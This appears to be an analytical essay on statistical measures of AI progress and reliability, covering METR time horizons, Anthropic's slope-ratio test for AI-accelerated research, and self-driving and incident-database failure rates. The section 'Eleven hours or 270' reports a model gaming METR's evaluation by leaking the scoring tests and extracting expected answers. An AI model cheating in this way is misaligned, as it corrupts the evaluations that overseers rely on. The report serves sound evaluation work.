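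The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one such possibility, that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals. The professionals' times on those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easier tasks, so METR would underestimate the longest horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

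### Eleven hours or 270

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one case, the model hid code in a preliminary submission to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated.

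| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The horizon hasn't grown since Opus 4.6 in February under the first rule, but it has doubled about once a month under the last. Extending the trend from Opus 4.6 at METR's slowest and fastest published rates gives about 20 and 36 hours for late June, and both values are within both intervals in the table. The measurement therefore doesn't help to choose between the rates, let alone detect a new break.

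Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. Counting them as failures assumes that a model that cheats could not have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models.

### Other tasks, other horizons

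The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, separately tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, or grew 2.8-fold a year, then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. By May 2026 two models had exceeded even the faster trend, but the institute said it was too early to call this a new trend. If errors around the trend are independent and equally likely to fall on either side, two successive models will both land above it a quarter of the time, so how far they exceed it is more informative than how many do.

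Naam argues that we can learn little about ordinary research work from METR's tasks. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI to estimate the 80% horizon on real internal tasks, which he puts at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Extrapolations from the ECI to METR's scale give values 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while specialists can be much faster. A constant gap of this sort would not change the doubling time. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict, which a difference in human speed can't easily explain. His OpenAI figure includes a correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so its exact size is uncertain.

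METR changed its tasks again in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. For instance, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

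Adding longer tasks addresses the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale, but changing the tasks again could also bend the series. Running the same models on the old and new suites would show how much of any bend comes from the tasks, as the two sets of horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 did in January.

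## Anthropic's slope-ratio test for faster progress

In April 2026, Anthropic began using a two-line fit like Epoch AI's in its safety assessments. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company checks its most capable models for a list of dangerous abilities, including automating AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives two ways a model could cross the threshold for this ability. It could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

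Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, so only a speed-up caused by AI counts, not one caused by hiring more researchers or buying more chips.

AI's contribution to progress is hard to measure directly, so Anthropic first checks whether progress has sped up at all. If it hasn't, Anthropic reasons, AI can't have sped it up. If it has, the company investigates why. Anthropic used to rule out a dangerous AI-driven speedup with a set of automated research tasks that its models failed, but recent models reach the human-level thresholds on nearly all of them.

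The reasoning has a gap, because AI could speed up research while something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it down by as much. The test must also be sensitive enough to detect a real speed-up. Ho and colleagues' version of the fit often raised false alarms, but these do little harm here because they only prompt an investigation. A missed speed-up is worse, since Anthropic would then wrongly clear a model.

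### The Anthropic index

Anthropic fitted Epoch AI's statistical model to its own mix of data, which covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the data on models comes from Epoch AI's public data, while most of the benchmarks are internal. Anthropic calls the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. Few models and benchmarks connect the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

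Anthropic takes each Claude model's best score at any setting and keeps only the models that advanced the company's own frontier. It splits this series at an earlier model, fits a line to each part, and divides the late slope by the early slope. A ratio of 2 means progress became twice as fast. Anthropic calculates the ratio with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest one and reports the range, rather than searching for the best date.

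For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), a blog post about this result, gives the slopes for two of the three breakpoints:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Anthropic says it removed groups of benchmarks and models to confirm that the ratio was relatively stable. But it concludes a few pages later that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method.

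Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check, refitting the whole index at each past release date with only the data available then. This is useful because every new model might look like a break when it comes out, for instance because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it. The system card doesn't give the results.

Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. On the index's S-shaped curve, a rise from 95% to 97.5% on a benchmark represents about seven times as large a capability gain as a rise from 50% to 52.5%. A few wrongly marked questions can therefore greatly change a strong model's estimated capability. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

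### How one model sets the ratio

Suppose the early line rises by b points a year, and the only model after the breakpoint comes out T years later and scores e points above that line. If the two lines have to join, the late slope is b + e/T and the ratio is

1 + e/(b·T).

A small T makes the ratio very sensitive to e. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview, it fitted a line to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview came out 61 days after Opus 4.6, when the line would have risen by only 2.3 points. The ratio is therefore about 1 + 5.8/2.3, or 3.6. A score only 2.3 points above the line would have given a ratio of 2.

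The next table shows how the ratio falls as the late segment gets longer. It assumes that models come out every two months and that all but the last lie exactly on the old trend.

| Models after the breakpoint | Ratio if the last is 5.8 points above trend | Ratio if the last is 2 points above trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

With the real release dates and Opus 4.6 on the old trend, the formula gives a ratio of 3.6 for a breakpoint at Opus 4.6. The equivalent calculation for a breakpoint at Opus 4.5 gives 1.9. One high score can therefore produce most of the published range. An error of 2 points is ordinary, since Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8. With only one model after the breakpoint, an error of that size would make steady progress look almost twice as fast.

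The ratio also depends on when the company announces a model. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Assigning the final score to that date would raise the ratio from 3.6 to more than 11. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later than it did, the ratio would have been 1.8. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have announced Mythos Preview at an earlier stage of development than usual because it didn't plan a general release.

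The post's title has the same problem. It multiplies the two months between the models by 4.28 to get 8.6 months of progress. But if Mythos Preview was five months ahead of the old trend, it delivered about seven months of progress in those two months. The author's reading of Anthropic's chart gives a gain of about 8 points, or six months of progress. A slope of 67.4 points a year would mean a gain of 11 points in those two months. The gains may differ because a joined line starts from the fitted trend, which can be below Opus 4.6's score.

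### Did AI cause the bend?

Because the overall trend had bent upwards, Anthropic could no longer use the slope ratio alone to rule out an AI-driven speed-up. It gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

The most direct evidence is that people made the advances behind the gains. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who said that the AI models available at the time hadn't helped significantly. The company says this is the evidence it can least support in public, because the research details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers some additional detail, but other outsiders can't check the claim.

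Anthropic also argues that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any speedup from AI came from earlier models. This is correct, and outsiders can check it from the order of events. However, it also makes the test less useful for its main purpose. If the slope had stayed flat, that would have shown only that earlier models hadn't sped up progress, not whether Mythos Preview could speed up work on its successors.

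The third reason is that making staff more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, partly because research also needs computing power to test ideas. The geometric mean of technical staff's estimates was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. Anthropic estimated that this sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what staff reported.

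This conclusion depends on the elasticity of progress to researchers' output, which Anthropic doesn't publish. If progress is proportional to productivity raised to the power ε (the elasticity), and a 40-fold productivity gain doubles the pace, then ε is about 0.19 and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimate the blog post cites, thinks a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. That implies an ε of about 0.40, in which case a 5.6-fold gain would double the pace. Outsiders can't check which elasticity is right.

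The fourfold figure is weak too. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it came from an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Staff chose from fixed options, and the question included an example of 1.25×, which may have influenced their answers. The poll also asked staff to compare against having no AI, whereas the slope ratio compares two periods in which Anthropic's staff already had Claude. Only the increase in AI's help between those periods could have steepened the slope, and that increase was presumably smaller than fourfold.

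Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that following up only positive claims creates a selection bias. Such follow-up can reduce the credit given to AI but can't find contributions that nobody noticed. The evidence is also internal to Anthropic.

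Anthropic calls the four reasons independent, but three of them rely on unpublished information from the company. It decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this decision mainly on its judgement from daily use that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, rather than on the slope ratio. In a survey, one of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

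Outside analysts have suggested size as another explanation. Greenblatt speculates that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with about 10²⁷ operations and that larger or better pretraining drove much of the gain. The blog post says this amount of computing roughly matches the industry's long-term trend, although it could be above Anthropic's own trend. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi also attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its size, because Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old line. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that Mythos Preview initially cost five times as much to use as the Opus models, which fits a larger model but doesn't prove it was one.

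If Mythos models form a larger class with its own, higher trend line, Anthropic's frontier would jump when the first one came out, as the frontier Epoch AI tracks did with the first reasoning models.

### A jump, a steeper trend or noise

Later models provide a better test than the original ratio. Opus 4.7 was only about 1.0 point above the old trend. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 scored it at 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. These scores came from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for previous launches. The gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is about 12 points a year, close to the old pace. Neither Opus model beat Mythos Preview, so Anthropic left the published ratios unchanged.

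In June, Anthropic reported a score of 161.3 for Mythos 5, which it also released to the public with more safeguards as Claude Fable 5. It gave a refitted score of 158.9 for Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.4 points in 63 days is a rate of 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old slope. In July, Anthropic reported 162.1 for Claude Opus 5, the first Opus model above the old trend.

The table compares these scores with the predictions of four possible explanations for Mythos Preview's result. The predictions all start from its June score of 158.9 and the earlier estimate that it was 5.8 points above trend.

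| Explanation | Mythos 5, June | Opus 5, July |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, with the old trend unchanged | 155.5 | 157.1 |
| A single jump, then the old slope | 161.3 | 162.9 |
| A lasting slope of 28.8 points a year | 163.9 | 167.4 |
| A lasting slope of 67.4 points a year | 170.5 | 178.9 |
| Measured score | 161.3 | 162.1 |
| 95% interval | 157.3 to 165.4 | 158.0 to 167.3 |

A single jump, or level shift, fits both scores best. A lasting slope of 67.4 points a year is far outside both intervals. The slower speed-up, to 28.8 points a year, is harder to exclude because it is within the interval for Mythos 5 and only just outside the one for Opus 5. Opus 5 also belongs to a different class from the two Mythos models, so a new Mythos model in July might have scored higher.

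Anthropic concludes that the old trend line has simply shifted up. It argues that if Mythos Preview had started a compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the old trend. This is reasonable, but Mythos 5 came out only two months after Mythos Preview. Even if progress had doubled in speed over those two months, Mythos 5 would have scored only about 2.3 points higher than it did, which is less than the uncertainty in its score. Anthropic's second argument also implies that Mythos Preview's contribution to later models would take time to appear.

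Noise seems unlikely, because Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all scored 5 to 6 points above the old trend. However, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which came out between the two Mythos models, were on the trend. The intervals may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times on random samples of 80% of the benchmarks. This method can understate the real spread by half, as with the date of the bend in METR's trend. If the intervals were twice as wide, even the first row of the table would fit the measured scores. The errors in the three high scores could also be related, because the models were tested on many of the same benchmarks. If Anthropic's mixture of benchmarks happens to suit its newest models, all three scores will be too high.

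A fit made of two lines joined at a breakpoint can't represent a jump, so it shows the jump as a steeper slope. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the slope ratio is 3.6 if only Mythos Preview follows it, about 2.5 once Mythos 5 is added, and about 2.1 with Opus 5 as well. The apparent speed-up shrinks with each addition, even though all three models fit a single jump with no change in slope. Adding a term for a level shift would separate the two effects, but estimating the new slope would then require several more releases.

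Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the calculation, although its score was nominally the highest, because that score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. However, Anthropic counted Mythos 5 as a new frontier model even though its interval overlaps heavily with Mythos Preview's. A single fixed rule would be better. The inconsistency doesn't hide a speed-up in this case, because including Opus 5 would have lowered the ratio. Anthropic calls the picture "not conclusive".

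External measurements also show no large acceleration. In a preliminary evaluation, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found results consistent with roughly on-trend progress, though the tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The blog post had forecast a 50% time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, assuming that METR's trend had sped up as much as the index. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. On Epoch AI's public index, Fable 5 was only half a point above the industry-wide trend. Some of the jump in Anthropic's series may therefore have been the company catching up with its competitors, though the two indices use different scales.

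Repeated level shifts can speed up average progress even if the slope between them never changes. On a trend of 13.6 points a year, a jump of 5.8 points every five months would double the average pace. If Anthropic moved its baseline up after each jump, it could find every new model on trend and miss the speed-up. A safer check would keep the trend line from before Mythos Preview and track how far ahead of it the company's models are. That lead was about five months in April and had not grown by July.

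## Self-driving car disengagements: cumulative failures and mileage

Capability scores don't show how often a system fails once people use it. Reliability engineers measure this by counting failures, and they usually plot N(t), the cumulative number of failures up to time t. For a car, they often measure t in miles, because a parked car has little chance to fail. The curve flattens if failures become rarer.

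The non-homogeneous Poisson process is the standard model for such a curve, and *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) applies it to AI. Its failure rate can change over time. The number of failures between any two moments follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the area under the rate curve between them, and counts in intervals that don't overlap are independent. Fitting the model to these separate counts avoids the false confidence that comes from fitting a line to a running total.

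A common form is the power law known as Crow-AMSAA, after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army agency where he developed it:

N(t) = λt^β,

where N(t) is the expected number of failures. The average rate so far is N(t)/t, and the current rate is always β times that average. If β is 1, the rate is constant. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer, and if it is above 1, they are becoming more frequent.

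Suppose a car has had 10 failures by 1,000 miles and 20 by 4,000. Failures doubled while mileage quadrupled, so 4^β = 2 and β is 0.5. The cumulative average at 4,000 miles is 20/4,000, or 0.005 failures a mile, and the current rate is β times that, or 0.0025. On this curve, the thirtieth failure should come at about 9,000 miles.

Twenty failures say little about the exact value of β, though. From those two totals alone, the 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.94. Long forecasts depend heavily on where in that range the true value lies. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, uses the curve to estimate how many test miles it would take to reach one death per 100 million miles. In his illustration, the answer is 4 trillion miles if β is 0.5 and about 10²¹ miles if β is 0.7. (Perrone, who runs a company that makes self-driving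 systems, uses β for what is 1 − β here.)

The curve also assumes that engineers keep fixing the faults they find, so that the rate falls towards zero. *Statistical Perspectives* doubts that this holds for AI, because AI's performance depends more on its surroundings than ordinary software's does, and some of its errors may be impossible to remove. One remedy it cites is to add a second Poisson process with a constant rate, which keeps the total rate above zero, much as the constant *a* stops a scaling law from falling to zero.

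### Counting by the mile

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report each car's monthly mileage and disengagements. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, either because the technology fails or because the test driver decides it is safer to take over. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) analysed four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019 in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*.

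| Company | Cars | Miles (thousands) | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had almost four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but Zoox had about seven times as many per mile.

In Hong and colleagues' model, car i has a disengagement rate of r(t)·x_i(t) on day t, where x_i(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and r(t) is a rate per thousand miles that all the company's cars share. Unlike the Crow-AMSAA example, this model uses calendar time, so it compares a mile driven in 2019 with one driven in 2018.

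For r(t) they tried three formulas from software testing (the Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull models), each with two or three constants and a fairly rigid shape. They also fitted a spline, a weighted sum of smooth rising curves. No weight can be negative, so the cumulative curve never falls, but its shape can follow the data more flexibly. They then refitted the spline many times, giving the cars random weights each time, to get an uncertainty band, and accepted a formula if its curve stayed inside the band. In their simulations, the band was too narrow for small fleets and became roughly accurate above 200 cars, a fleet size that only Cruise had.

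All three formulas stayed within the band for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, but none followed Pony AI's count closely. Hong and colleagues estimate that the rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles at Waymo, from 0.2 to 0.05 at Cruise and from 10 to 0.1 at Pony AI. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's starting rate is doubtful because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about 10 miles a day.

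Waymo's improvement is also less regular than it appears from those two figures. With the published constants for its best-fitting formula, the rate rises from 0.076 at the start to 0.094 after about eight months, then falls to 0.056 by the end.

### More scatter than a Poisson process allows

Whether Waymo improved at all depends on how much its monthly figures vary by chance. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, returned to the same 479 disengagements with a simpler model. They added up each company's events and miles by month and assumed that the events follow a Poisson distribution with mean

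miles × exp(a + b·t),

where t is the month. The rate per mile then changes by the same percentage every month, and b is negative if the cars are improving.

A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so a company that expects nine disengagements a month should see a standard deviation of three. To test this, Pan and colleagues took the squared gap between each month's actual and expected count and divided it by the expected count. They summed the results and divided the total by the number of months minus two, one for each fitted constant. The result, φ, should be close to 1. For Waymo it was 2.03, so the variance was about twice what the model predicts. If the model were correct, about 0.3% of 24-month series would have a value that high.

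This excess is called overdispersion, and it makes the ordinary standard errors too small by a factor of √φ. Waymo's slope was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month. Its ordinary standard error was 0.011, which puts the slope 1.9 standard errors below zero, a borderline significant result. Correcting for overdispersion raises the standard error to 0.016, and the slope is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero. The change in Waymo's rate between the first month and the last could have been anywhere from a 70% fall to a 27% rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that analysts should keep monitoring the rate and not report progress.

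| Company | Slope b | Corrected standard error | Dispersion φ | Spline's AIC advantage over the best formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | 0.016 | 2.03 | 13.5 |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 0.012 | 1.09 | 1.3 |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 0.042 | 2.99 | 19.0 |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 0.023 | 1.12 | −1.1 |

Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvement after the correction, while Zoox shows none. The values in the last column, which come from the earlier analysis, are large for the same two companies whose counts were overdispersed. Some of their extra scatter may therefore reflect real rises and falls in the failure rate around the smooth trend, although a flexible spline can also fit chance clusters of events. The correction widens the intervals but does not explain the scatter. Pan and colleagues mention bad months and changes in fleet or route as possible causes.

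Both analyses also depend on when test drivers decide to take over. A more tolerant driver would lower the disengagement rate without any change to the car, and the count excludes dangerous behaviour that no driver interrupted.

### A new release is a breakpoint

The failure rate may also be uneven because companies replace their software in batches. Growth curves describe one system that engineers gradually repair, but a release can change the whole fleet at once and may fix many faults while adding new ones.

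The 20 failures in the worked example also fit a car that failed once every 100 miles until a release at mile 1,000, and once every 300 miles afterwards. Its current failure rate is 0.0033 per mile, compared with 0.0025 under the power law, and will stay there until the next release. Over the next 12,000 miles at that rate, this car would fail about 40 times, compared with 20 under the power law. Both histories give 10 failures by mile 1,000 and 20 by mile 4,000, but the mileage of each failure might distinguish them, because the power law predicts five failures in the first 250 miles and a constant rate predicts only two or three.

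The simplest solution is a piecewise intensity, which gives each software version its own constant rate, equal to its failures divided by its miles. This is a level-shift model with known dates, so the analyst doesn't have to search for the breaks. Alternatively, the analyst can add a version covariate to the monthly model:

miles × exp(a + b·t + c·v),

where v is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. The release multiplies the failure rate by e^c, while b still measures gradual change. The estimate is most reliable if some cars run the old version while others run the new one on the same roads. If the whole fleet switches overnight, c includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time.

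Both methods need many failures. Suppose a fleet has 12 disengagements in the 100,000 miles before a release and 6 in the 100,000 miles after it. The rate has halved, but the likelihood-ratio statistic is only 2.0, well below the usual threshold of 3.84. With four times as many miles and events, the statistic would be 8.2, but dividing by Waymo's φ would reduce it to 4.0, just above the threshold. Waymo averaged only nine disengagements a month. According to Hong and colleagues, the California reports give the date, place and cause of each disengagement but not the software version.

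A change in where the cars drive can look like a software release in the data. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites. A rate that combines freeways and city streets could shift at that point even if the cars drove exactly as before on each.

### Crash rates up to 2026

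A car without a test driver has no disengagements of this kind, so recent studies of driverless cars look at crashes. US operators must report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, whereas news-based incident counts depend on what journalists cover. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways.

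| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human rate for injury crashes includes an adjustment for the 32% of such crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's advantage would be about 74%, which is still large.

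It is harder to tell whether Waymo's cars are getting safer. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% in Waymo's analysis of 170 million miles, 94% in its June 2026 update covering more than 220 million miles, and is now 95%. These figures are all cumulative. The latest rates imply only three serious crashes in total, and all three percentages are consistent with those crashes happening in the first 170 million miles. Even if the crash rate had never changed, three crashes would all fall within that period about a quarter of the time.

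Injury crashes are more common, and Waymo's reduction in them relative to human drivers has hardly changed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems, cites a reduction of 80% in an earlier analysis of 7.1 million Waymo miles, compared with 82% now. The benchmarks have changed since then, and Waymo has expanded to areas that may be harder to drive in. It's also possible that its software can't prevent many of the remaining crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. If other drivers cause crashes at a constant rate, the improvement would level off, as in the model with two Poisson processes.

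In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. If the crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

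In its own study, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. The two studies count different kinds of crash over different periods, and Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Comparing crashes per mile is therefore fair only if the miles were driven in similar conditions.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving injury or property damage across the US industry fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Mileage grew about 3.3-fold, so the number of incidents still almost doubled. These rates are rough because the paper interpolates mileage between occasional industry totals and company announcements. Few operators publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate individual operators' rates.

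### What AI agents would have to log

Pan and colleagues think that the same models could work for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, but that developers don't yet publish the necessary records. Developers would have to decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as an unsafe tool call or an action outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). They would also have to record exposure, for instance in hours of work or number of tool calls, and log which versions of the model, tools, memory and permission rules the agent used.

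A failure rate can be misleading if the unit of exposure is poorly chosen. If a new version makes twice as many tool calls per task and fails on the same share of tasks, its failure rate per call halves although its users are no better off. Failure counts also don't measure severity. Most agent failures do little harm but a few could be catastrophic, so risk can increase even when there are fewer failures.

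Failures may also trigger one another, which violates the assumption that separate intervals are independent. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation of a self-driving car's perception and positioning software in which an error in one part raised the error rate in others. Models that treated the parts as independent fitted the data worse. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates would greatly understate the chance that they all fail at once.

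An agent that modifies itself would create a new version with every change it keeps. Pan and colleagues would treat each change as a repair. Developers would test it independently, require a person to approve it if the consequences could be serious, and compare failure rates before and after. Pan and colleagues know of no public field data that would allow this comparison. Existing registries of AI incidents can show what kinds of failure occur, but failure rates can't be calculated from them without data on how much the systems were used.

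## News-reported AI incidents: self-driving crashes and deepfakes

No regulator collects reports of most AI failures, so researchers often count news stories instead. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection of mostly press coverage, held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, searched for breaks in the monthly counts of two groups of incidents from the database, those involving self-driving cars and those involving deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of people).

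A count of database entries is a loose measure of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched the same database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because two of them summarised whole groups of conversations.

### Correcting a news count

The monthly count of reported incidents can rise because AI systems fail more often per use, because people use them more, or because news outlets report more of the failures. Counts for the latest months are also too low, since some incidents haven't reached the news yet. Abraham and colleagues try to correct for reporting delays, AI use and media attention in turn.

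Nowcasting corrects for reporting delay by dividing a recent count by the share of incidents expected to have appeared by now. If 60% of incidents appear within a month and the database has 6 so far, the estimate is 10. Among deepfake incidents since 2021, half appeared within a day and 97.7% within four months. Self-driving incidents took 170 days on average. If its constants are in days, the delay distribution fitted to the self-driving incidents has a median of 17 days and implies that 18% of delays exceed six months. The correction covers only the last six months, so it would miss those incidents.

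The analysis divides self-driving incidents by the miles that companies report to California, to correct for how much the cars are driven. The mileage figures cover only December 2020 to November 2024, so the analysis uses raw incident counts outside that period. Deepfakes need a different measure of use, which is discussed below.

The deepfake model adjusts for public attention by including monthly Google searches for the word "deepfake". A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the 95% interval runs from 15% fewer to about four times as many. Incidents can also cause searches to rise, as happened after fake images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, so adjusting for searches can remove part of a real increase in incidents.

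The paper does not correct the self-driving series for media attention, on the grounds that bursts of coverage are brief. But one of its own examples shows how coverage can distort the series. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Measured risk rose in the news-based series, because the suspension itself attracted coverage.

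Attention can bias the trend in reported incidents upward or downward. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public interest inflates the database's counts as AI use grows, but that a much larger effect is probably the drop in coverage of incidents that have become routine.

### Six phases

Abraham and colleagues borrow their categories from the way health agencies track epidemics. A disease is endemic if it persists at a fairly steady level. They assign each month to a phase based on its risk level, measured in standard deviations from the average, and the slope of that level over three months.

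| Phase | Risk level | Three-month trend | Self-driving months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents | – | 73 |
| Rare occurrence | Low | Rising | 0 |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Any | Rising | 16 |
| Endemic, unmitigated | High | Flat or falling | 13 |
| Endemic, mitigated | Medium | Flat or falling | 26 |
| Rare, mitigated | Low | Flat or falling | 0 |

The phases are meant for governments, which might only monitor a rare harm but investigate an expanding one. With so few incidents, though, a single crash can make a trend count as rising, because the slope only has to exceed 0.05 and one crash after two months without any gives a slope of 0.5. The results also depend on the cutoff for high risk, which the paper sets at 0.3 standard deviations. In its sensitivity analysis, any cutoff below 0.5 puts 30% of months in the endemic, unmitigated phase, but the 10% in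 the table corresponds to a cutoff of 0.5 or more.

The researchers identified the phases with a hidden Markov model for self-driving cars, whose risk seemed to rise and fall repeatedly, and with PELT for deepfakes, whose risk seemed to shift once and stay there. Only the hidden Markov model can return to an earlier state, so the choice of method is a weak basis for the contrast they later draw between self-driving cars and deepfakes.

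### More states than values

The self-driving series has 75 incidents in 128 months, from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57% of the months have none. Abraham and colleagues fitted a model with six hidden states, each with its own normal distribution, even though the monthly counts take only five values (0 to 4).

A normal distribution suits such data badly. Its density at the centre is about 0.4/σ, so a state that contains only empty months keeps fitting better as its σ shrinks towards zero. Each tenfold cut in σ adds 2.3 to the log-likelihood of every such month, or 168 over the 73 empty months, without adding parameters. The best fit therefore gives each count its own infinitely narrow state, and a month's hidden state is then just a label for its number of incidents. BIC can't choose the number of states, because its likelihood term has no upper limit.

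Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this. They report no formal model selection, say they kept six states to match the six phases, and suggest using a model for counts instead. Such a model might find no phases. If 75 incidents fell at random over 128 months at a constant rate, 56% of the months would have no incidents, which is almost exactly the observed share.

### A test against mandatory reports

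California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days, whether or not a journalist notices. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the news-based series over a shared period that they give as January 2019 to February 2025, or 85 months. (Those dates span only 74 months.)

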